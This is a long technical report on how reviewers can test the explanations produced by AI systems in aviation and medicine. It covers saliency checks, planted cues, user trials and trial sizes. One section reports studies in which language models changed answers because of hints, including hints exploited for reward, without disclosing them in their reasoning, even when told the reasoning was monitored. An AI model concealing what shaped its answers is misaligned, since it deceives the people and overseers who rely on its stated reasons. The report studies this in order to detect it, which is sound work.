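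Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced nearly the same maps whether or not the network's weights were random, so they could not have helped an engineer find a fault in the network. Simple gradients and GradCAM passed the test because their maps changed when the weights were randomised. The maps that failed still looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, much as edge-detection software does without a trained model. A reviewer should therefore ask for a measured comparison of the maps instead of judging them by eye.

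This test can reward uninformative maps and penalise faithful ones. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score because two noisy maps never resemble each other. A faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the later layers are random. For example, if the early layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, later layers cannot make the lake affect the output. Guided Backpropagation did better than simple gradients when Binder and colleagues covered the image regions each method marked as important.

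If a saliency map stays the same when all the model's weights are randomised, the applicant still needs to explain why. But a reviewer should not rank explanation methods by how much their maps change in this test.

### Removing or changing the inputs named as important

The most common test changes the data instead of the model. Engineers take the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, replace them with neutral values one after another, and record how far the output moves. They then do the same with inputs chosen at random. The explanation fails if replacing its top-ranked inputs moves the output no further than replacing random ones. Engineers can also run the test in reverse, starting from an empty input and restoring the top-ranked parts first.

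Suppose the diversion assistant gives airport B a score of 80 and lists runway length as the main reason and weather as a minor one. The engineers replace B's runway length with the average for similar airports, and the score drops to 55. Replacing the weather in the same way lowers the score only to 76. The explanation passes for this flight, but it would fail if the two results were reversed.

The main objection is that deleting inputs creates cases unlike any the model has seen, so the output may change because the case is unfamiliar and not because useful information is missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect on an image classifier that was normally about 77% accurate. When they replaced a random 90% of each image with a constant colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. When they retrained the network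 on images altered the same way, accuracy reached 63.5%, so most of the original drop came from the images being unfamiliar.

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining to fix this problem. For each explanation method, they removed the inputs it ranked highest from all the training and test images, trained new networks, and measured the loss of accuracy. Many popular methods were no better than choosing inputs at random. However, retraining produces a different model, which can learn to rely on information that the original did not use. If engineers deleted runway length from the assistant's records and retrained, the new model could partly recover it from the correlated hospital data, and runway length would wrongly appear unimportant.

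Cai and colleagues found a related distortion. An input can count against one answer because it is evidence for another. When engineers remove only the inputs with the highest positive scores, such inputs stay in the data and the retrained model learns from them. Their method instead keeps the highest-ranked inputs, removes the rest, and adjusts only the last layer of the original network, which stays closer to the model under review. It can also run about 100 times faster than full retraining, using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds.

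Other repairs change the original training or the replacement values. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Out-of-Distribution Problem, 2021) proposes a simple change to how developers train the model. For the assistant, this could mean leaving some inputs blank during training, so that the training covers cases such as a missing weather report. This would also be useful in service.

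Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 explanation methods and found that the best-scoring method depended on the value used to replace the removed input. They proved that this can happen even with a simple linear model, where replacing with zeros favours one group of methods and adding random noise favours another. None of the existing replacements they tested both removed the information and kept the images realistic, so they designed one to suit the particular network. The reverse test gave more stable rankings, but 80% of its score came from highly unrealistic images.

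Researchers still use these tests. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses both directions and two kinds of replacement because the results are sensitive to such settings. A manufacturer could do the same, choosing the replacements before seeing any results. For data like the assistant's, real values from comparable airports are better than zeros, because a runway length of zero is impossible.

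### Repeating with near-identical inputs

Two almost identical cases with the same output should normally have similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured this by searching close to each case for the neighbour that gives the largest value of:

change in the explanation ÷ change in the input

A high value means that a tiny change in the input can produce a very different explanation. In one example, a change to a photograph of a dog that a person would hardly notice moved the network's confidence in the breed only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but made the saliency map look quite different. The assistant's display might fail in this way by naming runway length as the main reason when the predicted fuel on landing is 2,400 kg, and the weather when it is 2,410 kg, although the scores have barely changed.

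The figure has no natural pass mark, so it is mostly useful for comparing methods. Dehghani tested a language-model explanation method similarly, averaging an overlap score across ten prompts.

A display that always read "B first: longer runway" would pass a stability test perfectly, but its explanation would often be false. An unstable explanation can also be faithful, if the model itself is unstable. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) points out that stability measures assume a smooth model, one whose output changes gradually. Engineers should therefore record the model's scores next to the explanations. If both jump at the same point, the problem is in the model, and the crew may need a warning that the choice is close.

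### Comparing methods that should agree

A manufacturer can also explain the same output with two methods and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, set out several measures for this. The simplest is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common:

agreement = number of inputs in both top-k lists ÷ k

If LIME and SHAP each list the five inputs that contributed most to ranking B first, and three inputs appear on both lists, agreement is 0.6. Stricter measures also require the inputs to be in the same order, or to push the score in the same direction. A difference in direction is especially serious. If one method shows that the fuel margin raised B's score and the other shows that it lowered the score, the crew should not see either explanation until the engineers know which is right.

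Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered this kind of disagreement. In 86% of the responses to a separate survey of 24 data scientists, respondents reported either choosing arbitrarily, such as by picking a favourite method, or having no way to choose.

LIME and SHAP define a contribution differently, so they can disagree without either being wrong. Both probe the model with altered inputs, so unrealistic inputs could distort both explanations in the same way and make them agree on a wrong answer. Comparing them is an easy way to find flights that need a closer look. Engineers can then settle a disagreement by changing the disputed input and rerunning the model.

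### Planting a known cue

None of the tests so far compares the explanation with a known correct answer. Engineers can do this by running the explanation method on a model they can read, such as the simple points system that the assistant's manufacturer considered. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) calls this a white box check. If the method misreports the points system, engineers have little reason to trust it on a neural network. Even if it gets the points system right, the network may still be too complex for it.

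Another way is to plant a cue and confirm that the model uses it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital's tag only to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. Networks trained on these images learned to associate the tag with that age group. The researchers also used a striped pattern and a blurred background as cues, and trained normal networks for comparison. They counted a network as dependent on a cue only if adding the cue to other images changed its answer more than 85% of the time.

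When the researchers knew about the cue and examined images containing it, the saliency methods could detect the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. On images without the cue, the methods could not reliably distinguish a network that depended on it from a normal one. They also marked the cue as important for networks that did not use it.

The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend an image classifier for use, with the help of three kinds of explanation. None of the three helped people who had not been told about a possible cue. Only one method helped people who had been told. It measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names, and it worked only for visible cues.

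*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports a more positive result, that explanations contain a significant amount of information about unknown cues. The two findings are compatible if software can detect statistical differences that people miss when they look at the maps. Still, passing a planted-cue test shows that an explanation can reveal a cue the tester already had in mind, and is much weaker evidence that it would reveal one nobody suspected.

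### How often language models disclose what influenced them

Planting cues is also the main way to test written rationales. Researchers ask a language model the same question twice, adding a hint towards a particular answer the second time. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. Randomising the model's weights would not be a useful test here, because the model would then produce gibberish.

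Anthropic's experiments of 2025 used six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes them and used the same six categories:

- an expert's opinion
- a claim that the model gave this answer earlier
- a pattern in the position of the answers
- an answer key hidden in the question's metadata
- details of how an automatic grader works
- an answer that someone obtained without authorisation

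When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length is not evidence of faithfulness. Further training that rewarded correct answers increased disclosure modestly and then stopped helping. When models learned in training to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

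Young ran the test on 12 models with openly available weights, using 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of those. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. Models acknowledged hints framed as unauthorised information 79.4% of the time, hints framed as an expert's opinion 53.9%, and hints framed as their own earlier answer only 35.5%.

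DeepSeek-R1 appears in both studies, and its disclosure rate rose from 39% to 74.8%, so the difference between the studies doesn't show that newer models disclose much more. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement, and possible updates to the hosted model. Comparing older and newer models from the same developer in the same test is fairer, and suggests some progress, at least on obvious hints. DeepSeek's newer model scored 15 points higher than R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 12 points higher than the older QwQ-32B.

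Measured faithfulness also depends on the scoring method. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three scoring methods to the same outputs and got overall faithfulness rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under one method and seventh under another. Some methods count any mention of the hint as faithful, while others require the reasoning to show that the answer depended on it.

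A pilot would normally read only a model's final answer, which can be much less informative than its reasoning. A rough keyword count in *Lie to Me* found the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

How a cue reaches the model also matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, before asking for advice. The information came either in the user's message or through a software tool, and either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. They counted only questions on which a model stayed neutral without the cue, to exclude cases where it would have taken a firm position anyway.

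All 15 models recorded their decision to follow the preference less often when it came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer it. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. Gema and colleagues also calculated how often a cue influences an answer silently:

silent influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that disclose it)

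If half the answers follow the cue and 40% of those disclose it, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the cue without disclosing it. This figure is more useful to a reviewer than the disclosure rate alone, because a model that rarely follows a cue does little harm by failing to mention it.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found the same problem in ordinary questions without planted hints, where a model may give the same answer to two contradictory questions and justify each differently. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into models' own reasoning. The text reliably changed the models' answers, but they seldom mentioned it when explaining those answers.

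### A more favourable test of written rationales

A written rationale can leave something out and still help people anticipate what the model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Give the model a real case, such as a patient's details, and record its answer and explanation.
2. Pick a similar real case that differs in one or two details.
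3. Ask a separate predictor how the model will answer the second case, first without the explanation and then with it.
4. Run the model on the second case and see which prediction was right.

The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanations remove:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right about the assistant's first choice in 80 of 100 diversions without the explanations and 86 with them, the explanations have cut its errors from 20 to 14, a gain of 30%. Mayne and colleagues found gains of 11% to 37% across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about how it works.

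But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between two groups of pedestrians and justified staying on course by citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders of the two groups, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues argue that planted hints will stop working as a test once models become too capable to fall for them. That may happen eventually, but Gema and colleagues still found that answers followed the hint in roughly half of cases. The prediction test's weak point is the choice of similar cases. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped both people and software predict a model's answers, but how much they helped depended on how the researchers built the cases.

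*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports a deeper objection, that such tests measure whether outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works inside. The objection is true, but consistency is still useful to a pilot who relies on the assistant's reasons to judge what it would do if the weather changed. Measures meant to get closer to the inner process also have problems. One in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) removes the written reasoning and measures how far the answer shifts, but the answer shifted less for the more faithful of two models, the opposite of what the measure should show.

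*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) recommends using several measures, because training a model to do well on one may not improve the others. A manufacturer that trains its assistant to pass a planted-cue test should therefore hold back a different test for evaluation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls for standards that state what each measure captures and where it fails, instead of a search for one universal score.

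### What this means for a product that explains itself in prose

A cockpit assistant gets most of its information from data feeds, and medical software from patient records. Both sources are much closer to the tool condition than to a hint in the user's question, and Gema and colleagues found less disclosure in the tool condition. The rates may not carry over, because the cues in that study were personal preferences rather than weather reports or blood tests. The manufacturer should test with cues in the product's own feeds, in the raw form the product will receive.

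The test should also score the text that the pilot or doctor reads. A good disclosure rate in hidden reasoning is useful to engineers and investigators, but it does not help a pilot or doctor who never sees that reasoning.

Until such tests succeed, it would be safer for conventional software to display a counterfactual in a fixed sentence, such as "With A's runway length, B would rank second."

### A planted-cue test on the diversion assistant

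Suppose a new version of the assistant uses a language model that reads the data feeds and writes the ranking with its reasons. The engineers worry that an airline's commercial preferences will influence the ranking without appearing in the reasons shown to the crew. They prepare 600 simulated diversions and run each one with and without a note in the airline's feed that favours a particular airport. They repeat every run several times to separate the note's effect from random variation.

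In 200 of the 600 cases, the note consistently moves the favoured airport into first place. The displayed explanation names the note in 170 of these, or 85%, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 89%. Whether this is a pass depends on the rule:

| Rule set before the test | Result |
|---|---|
| The measured rate must be at least 80% | Pass |
| The whole interval must be above 80% | Fail |
| The measured rate must be at least 90% | Fail |

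Under the second rule, 172 disclosures would have been enough. With a margin that small, a manufacturer that chose its rule after the test could pick the one that gave the result it wanted. The manufacturer must also define in advance what counts as naming the note. If 25 of the 170 explanations mention the note without linking it to the ranking, a stricter definition gives 145 out of 200, or 72.5%.

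The engineers also need to check the 400 cases in which the note changed nothing. An explanation that always gave the note as the cause would score 100% on the first 200 cases and be false in all the others. The engineers should also examine each of the 30 failures, where the note affected the result but the explanation left it out. That is 5% of all 600 cases, which might be tolerable if the failures were spread evenly, but not if most of them involved a sick passenger.

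Mentioning the commercial note 85% of the time seems too low for a cockpit. When the note decided the order, about one crew in seven would read an explanation that omitted it. The simplest remedy is probably to remove commercial notes from the model's input, so that the explanation doesn't need to mention them.

Suppose the manufacturer improves the explanations instead, and the next test finds no failures in 300 cases where the note changed the ranking. The true failure rate could still be close to 1%. At a rate of exactly 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the test only just rules out that rate with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a failure. Either result would apply only to this kind of note.

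### Which tests need the model's weights

| Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Randomise the weights | The weights |
| Shuffle the labels, or remove inputs and retrain | The training data and the means to train a new model |
| Keep the top inputs and adjust the last layer | The weights and some of the training data |
| Plant a cue in the training data | The training data and the means to train a new model |
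| Insert text into a language model's reasoning | A way to write into the reasoning |
| Remove or change inputs without retraining | The running system |
| Repeat with near-identical inputs | The running system |
| Compare two explanation methods | The running system for LIME and common forms of SHAP, the weights for methods based on gradients |
| Plant a cue in the inputs | The running system |
| Predict the answer to a similar case | The running system |

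"The running system" here means one that lets the tester set the inputs, repeat a run and see the explanation each time. A finished cockpit unit may not allow this, so the manufacturer would have to supply a test version with the same model. A company that rents a language model over the internet can run the last five tests, except for gradient-based comparisons, but it must make sure the supplier does not change the model between testing and use in service.

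## Testing whether an explanation helps its user

To find out whether an explanation helps its users, a manufacturer has to watch people make decisions with it and without it. An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness and still not help users decide better when to follow the system. In one experiment with US clinicians, heat maps showed that a model was basing its pneumonia assessments partly on patients' bones, yet some clinicians still followed its advice.

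### Why satisfaction and trust are poor measures

Questionnaires are the easiest way to collect evidence. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for understandability and trust. Cartocci (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, studied how heat maps affect controllers' workload, acceptance and intention to use a tool. These measures matter because people may switch off a display they dislike, but they don't show whether a controller would catch a mistake.

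People can also prefer explanations that don't improve their decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked people to judge whether beer reviews were positive, with help from an AI. Among participants who saw the AI's answer with phrases highlighted by an expert, 70% rated its help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the answer and a confidence figure. The two groups' decisions were about equally accurate.

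Stated trust is even harder to interpret, because how much users should trust advice depends on whether it is correct. A display that made pilots trust good and bad rankings equally would score well on a questionnaire even though it performed badly in flight. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring objective performance and recovery from errors as well as confidence and trust.

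### The two error rates

Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. People can fail at either, so a test needs two rates:

accepted wrong advice = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations

rejected right advice = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) uses "overreliance" for accepting incorrect AI advice and "underreliance" for rejecting correct advice. Automation bias, the subject of Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), increases overreliance.

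Suppose crews handle 100 simulated diversions. The diversion assistant ranks a suitable airport first in 80 of them and an unsuitable one in the other 20. Crews who reject a bad ranking always find a suitable airport themselves.

| | Ranking only | Ranking with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
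| Good decisions overall | 84 of 100 | 84 of 100 |

Overall accuracy is the same, but the reasons have made the crews much more likely to follow bad advice. That is a poor trade-off in a cockpit, because accepting an airport with a closed runway could kill people, while rejecting a good one may add a few minutes to the flight.

A test that included only correct advice would miss this. In the example, it would show that the reasons raised accuracy from 90% to 97.5%. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a study that included only correct advice, and acknowledges this as a limitation.

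### What the experiments have found

Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations improved decisions. Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made participants agree with it more often would raise their scores. For their own study, they chose cases on which the AI and people were about equally accurate, and recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: beer reviews, book reviews and questions from a law school admission test.

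On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw the words that most influenced the AI were right 88% of the time, not a significant difference. On both the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong.

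*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 clinicians from 13 US states on written cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps with the models' predictions.

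| | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no heat map | +2.9 points |
| Standard model, heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no heat map | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, heat map | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heat maps recovered 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heat maps may therefore have helped modestly, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians worse off than with no AI. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps marked signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

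Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduce overreliance under some conditions. Their participants looked for a maze's exit with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. In the largest mazes, people who saw a highlight of the AI's proposed route accepted fewer wrong exits than those who saw only its answer. In small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference. When the researchers wrote out the route as a list of directions ("left, left, up"), people accepted wrong exits about as often as they did with no explanation.

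More recent evidence puts the average benefit of explanations close to zero. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. AI support with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no support, but by only 0.09 compared with the same kind of AI support without explanations. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the gain of 0.09 would be less than one percentage point.

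Even this gain may be overstated, because it fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant when Haag left out the studies with a high risk of bias. Feature attributions, similar cases and counterfactuals did not differ significantly from each other. Haag measured overall accuracy in classification tasks, so the analysis can't show whether users accepted more wrong advice despite a small average gain.

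*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) found that explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data. The explanations did not measurably reduce people's ability to override wrong advice, but splitting the advice by type of data did, so more detail can make people defer more.

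The test closest to the diversion assistant is Zhang and colleagues' trial of their cockpit prototype. In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport and the system recommended Hanover. Hanover looked like a good choice, but other flights bound for Hamburg were also heading there, and the system did not account for traffic. Six of the eight pilots who received only recommendations chose Hanover without thinking of the traffic. So did three of the eight who had also received the system's hints about nearby airports during normal flight, and one of the eight who saw the same airport data without any AI.

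The researchers had told all the pilots that the AI considered nothing beyond what its table showed. Most of those who received only recommendations still didn't ask what was missing, so a general warning about the system's limits was not enough for them. But the experiment can't show whether the coloured marks that explained the ranking helped or hurt, because it did not compare recommendations with and without explanations, and the groups were tiny.

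### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement is explained by how much effort checking takes. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. When the answer to a large maze is explained with a highlighted line, people check it, because following the line is far quicker than solving the maze. They tend to accept the answer unchecked when the explanation is a long list of directions, which is nearly as tedious to follow as finding the exit. In another of their experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money.

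The assistant's designers can therefore ask whether a pilot could check the stated reason faster than they could compare the airports themselves. "Fuel on landing: 8 minutes above reserve" passes this test because the pilot can compare it with the flight computer, but "Weather contributed 22.5 points" fails because the pilot has nothing to compare it with.

It also matters whether the explanation **exposes the error**. A route that crosses a wall is plainly wrong. A heat map over a patient's collarbone is a clue only to someone who knows how to read the map and asks why the model would need the collarbone. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), air traffic controllers used a display that showed which aircraft an automated agent considered relevant. They noticed that the agent treated a faster aircraft as relevant when it was closing on a slower one at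 only 12 knots, and concluded that the agent was too cautious. They could do this because deciding which aircraft matter is part of their job. The evaluation sessions were informal and had no comparison group, so they show that controllers can diagnose an error this way but not how often they would.

Explanations can help people correct their own mistakes. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, members of the public interpreted radiology reports. In some cases, seeing the AI's explanation led them to the correct answer even though their first answer and the AI's were both wrong. An explanation is unlikely to help in this way when the system never had the missing fact, as with the traffic at Hanover.

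**Expertise** has mixed effects on how much an explanation helps. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most of its mistakes were easy for people to spot. Skilled users may therefore get more from an explanation of a bad answer, but they may have less to gain overall. The imaging review describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy in reading brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

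Personality may matter too. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of single outputs reduced overreliance among people who do not particularly enjoy effortful thinking, but increased it among those who do. Most designers would expect the opposite. The finding is a good reason not to test a display only on keen volunteers.

Time pressure makes checking harder. In Zhang and colleagues' simulator study, pilots often checked only the first airport on the list when a passenger had a heart attack, but usually compared several after an engine failure. An explanation that works in a quiet test room may go unread in an emergency. But the Hanover mistake occurred in the one scenario with no time pressure, so giving crews more time does not solve the problem on its own.

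The averages may also be pessimistic because most participants are new to the system. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to whether people can learn when to rely on an AI. Learning on the job could help a radiologist who reads dozens of scans a day and later finds out which diagnoses were right. It would help pilots much less, since those in the cockpit study had carried out a median of only 1.5 diversions in their careers. They would have to learn the assistant's weaknesses in a simulator.

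### A trial that a reviewer could ask for

An explanation's effect varies so much with the task and the display that a manufacturer can't rely on published averages. If the assistant's safety case depends on crews noticing bad rankings, the reviewer can ask for a randomised trial to test whether they do.

The participants should be working pilots from several airlines, including some with little experience, and none should have helped design the display. They should fly as crews, since that is how they would make the decision. The workload should be realistic, with radio calls, checklists and a cabin crew asking for instructions. Medical researchers have shown how to do this. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 clinicians worked through 12 time-critical emergencies, hearing each case in a voiceover while the display filled with information. In *Eye tracking insights into physician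 behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors examined a mannequin before an experimenter playing a nurse asked them for a prescription.

The wrong advice in the test needs the most thought. It should come from failures that engineers found when testing the assistant, such as a ranking based on an old weather report. It should appear with the explanation the assistant actually produces, because a better one written by hand would test the writer's explanation instead. Some errors should be visible in the stated reasons, and others should depend on facts the assistant never receives. Independent pilots should confirm beforehand which rankings are wrong. In the intensive-care study, doctors who tried out the cases agreed with the researchers' labels of safe and unsafe advice 93% of the time.

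The share of wrong advice must be high enough for the trial to measure overreliance but low enough that participants keep trusting the system. Even one wrong ranking in four is far more than an approved assistant should produce, and crews who keep seeing errors will probably become more careful. The trial is therefore likely to underestimate how often crews would accept wrong advice in service. The difference between the groups is more reliable than either group's rate.

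The comparison group should see the same ranking, airport data, confidence figure and warnings, with only the reasons removed. If the confidence figure were removed too, nobody could tell whether the figure or the reasons had helped. The manufacturer could add a third group that sees false reasons. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the factors in an explanation and their contributions, and showed the result to clinicians without telling them it had been shuffled. If crews did just as well with false reasons as with real ones, the content of the real ones would not be what helped them.

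The manufacturer and the reviewer should agree on the pass marks before anyone flies. For the assistant, they might be:

1. Crews who see the reasons accept significantly less wrong advice than crews who do not.
2. The results rule out a rise of more than five percentage points in rejected right advice.
3. No crew that sees the reasons accepts an airport the aircraft cannot safely reach.

The second mark is needed because a display could pass the first by making pilots suspicious of everything. The third is needed because an improvement may not be enough. If the assistant ranks an unsuitable airport first in 3% of diversions, cutting accepted wrong advice from 40% to 25% would cut the share of diversions in which pilots follow that advice from 1.2% to 0.75%. That is worthwhile, but some of the remaining errors could be catastrophic, and other safeguards would have to deal with them.

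### How many people it takes

Suppose the manufacturer expects the reasons to cut accepted wrong advice from 40% to 25%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The standard formula for the number of independent judgements in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.40 − 0.25)² ≈ 149

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Each group needs about 150 judgements of wrong advice.

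These need not come from 150 people, but several judgements by one person are not independent. Someone who accepts one bad ranking is more likely to accept the next. To allow for this, the manufacturer multiplies the 150 by:

1 + (wrong cases per person − 1) × correlation

With ten wrong cases per person and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. Each group then needs 285 judgements, which means 29 people. Other designs give different numbers:

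| Wrong cases per person | Judgements per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 165 | 83 |
| 4 | 195 | 49 |
| 10 | 285 | 29 |
| 20 | 435 | 22 |

Going from ten wrong cases to twenty doubles each person's work but reduces each group by only seven people. The correlation is also a guess until the manufacturer runs a small pilot study. If it were 0.3, the design with ten wrong cases would need 56 people per group instead of 29.

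In an airliner, the "person" in this calculation is a crew of two, because the crew makes one decision. Two groups of 29 crews would need 116 pilots. If one ranking in four is wrong, each crew would also have to handle 40 diversions, which would take almost seven hours at ten minutes each. Four wrong cases and 12 right ones would take less than three hours, but the trial would then need 49 crews per group.

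Testing the second pass mark may take more crews than testing the first. Suppose crews in both groups reject 10% of correct advice, and each crew sees 30 correct rankings. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of five percentage points in that rejection rate, the manufacturer would need about 74 crews per group. With 29 crews per group, it could expect to rule out only a rise of about eight points or more. A manufacturer that planned the trial around wrong advice alone could end up without adequate evidence on whether crews reject more correct advice.

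Such a trial is expensive, and the reviewer could reasonably accept a cheaper version. Most crews could work through the cases on a desktop simulator, and a smaller number could repeat some of them in a full cockpit to check whether the workload changes the result.

### What existing usability tests already cover

Manufacturers of aircraft and medical devices already have to study how people use their products. EASA's *Concept Paper* describes CS 25.1302, the flight deck rule on crew errors, and its guidance as a valid starting point for AI that assists a crew. A trial in which some of the AI's advice is deliberately wrong would also directly test the relevance specified in EXP-12, and the manufacturer could include some of the cases in simulator sessions it has to hold anyway.

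The guidance for CS 25.1302 treats the probability of crew error as impossible to predict. People should therefore use a 25% acceptance rate from a trial to help choose between displays, but should not use it in the safety assessment as if it were a component's failure rate.

A reviewer has a weaker basis for requesting the trial in air traffic control. EASA points out that the EU regulation on air traffic services does not require human factors work in equipment design. But the regulation does require the safety assessment of a change to cover the people involved, and the reviewer could request the trial on that basis.

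For medical devices, the international standard IEC 62366-1 sets out a process for finding and reducing errors in use. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users in the final test. If one user in ten makes a particular mistake, there is about a 79% chance that at least one of 15 participants will make it (1 − 0.9¹⁵). A test of this size is useful for finding faults in a display, but it is far too small to distinguish an error rate of 40% from one of 25%.

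A usability test of the stroke software can show whether radiologists see the marked region and understand the score, but only a comparison can show whether the marks make them more likely to overlook a stroke that the software missed.

It makes sense to run the usability test first, because paying for 58 crews to try a display is wasteful if the first five misread it. Whether the larger trial is needed depends on what the applicant claims. If conventional software removes every airport that would endanger the aircraft, a usability test may be enough to check the reasons on the display. If the applicant is relying on the crew to reject those airports, the reviewer should ask for the larger trial.

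## Running the review from first meeting to decision

No official procedure seems to cover the whole review of an AI system's explanations, but sector rules and guidance contain most of the parts, and a reviewer can put them in order.

| Step | Basis in current rules | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree the intended use and who needs explanations | EASA's EXP-01, EXP-02 and EXP-10, as guidance; the AI Act's technical file | Doing this before the applicant designs its tests |
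| 2. Fix the claims each explanation must support | Normal practice where there is a safety case | Writing claims about the explanations themselves |
| 3. Set pass marks | Article 9 of the AI Act, for tests of the system | Applying the same rule to explanations |
| 4. Check the file | Usual wherever approval comes before sale | Asking how the applicant chose its examples |
| 5. Rerun a sample on unseen cases | EU vehicle authorities run their own tests, and notified bodies can | Using these powers on explanations |
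| 6. Examine the user trial | Usability tests for cockpits and medical devices | Trials that include wrong advice |
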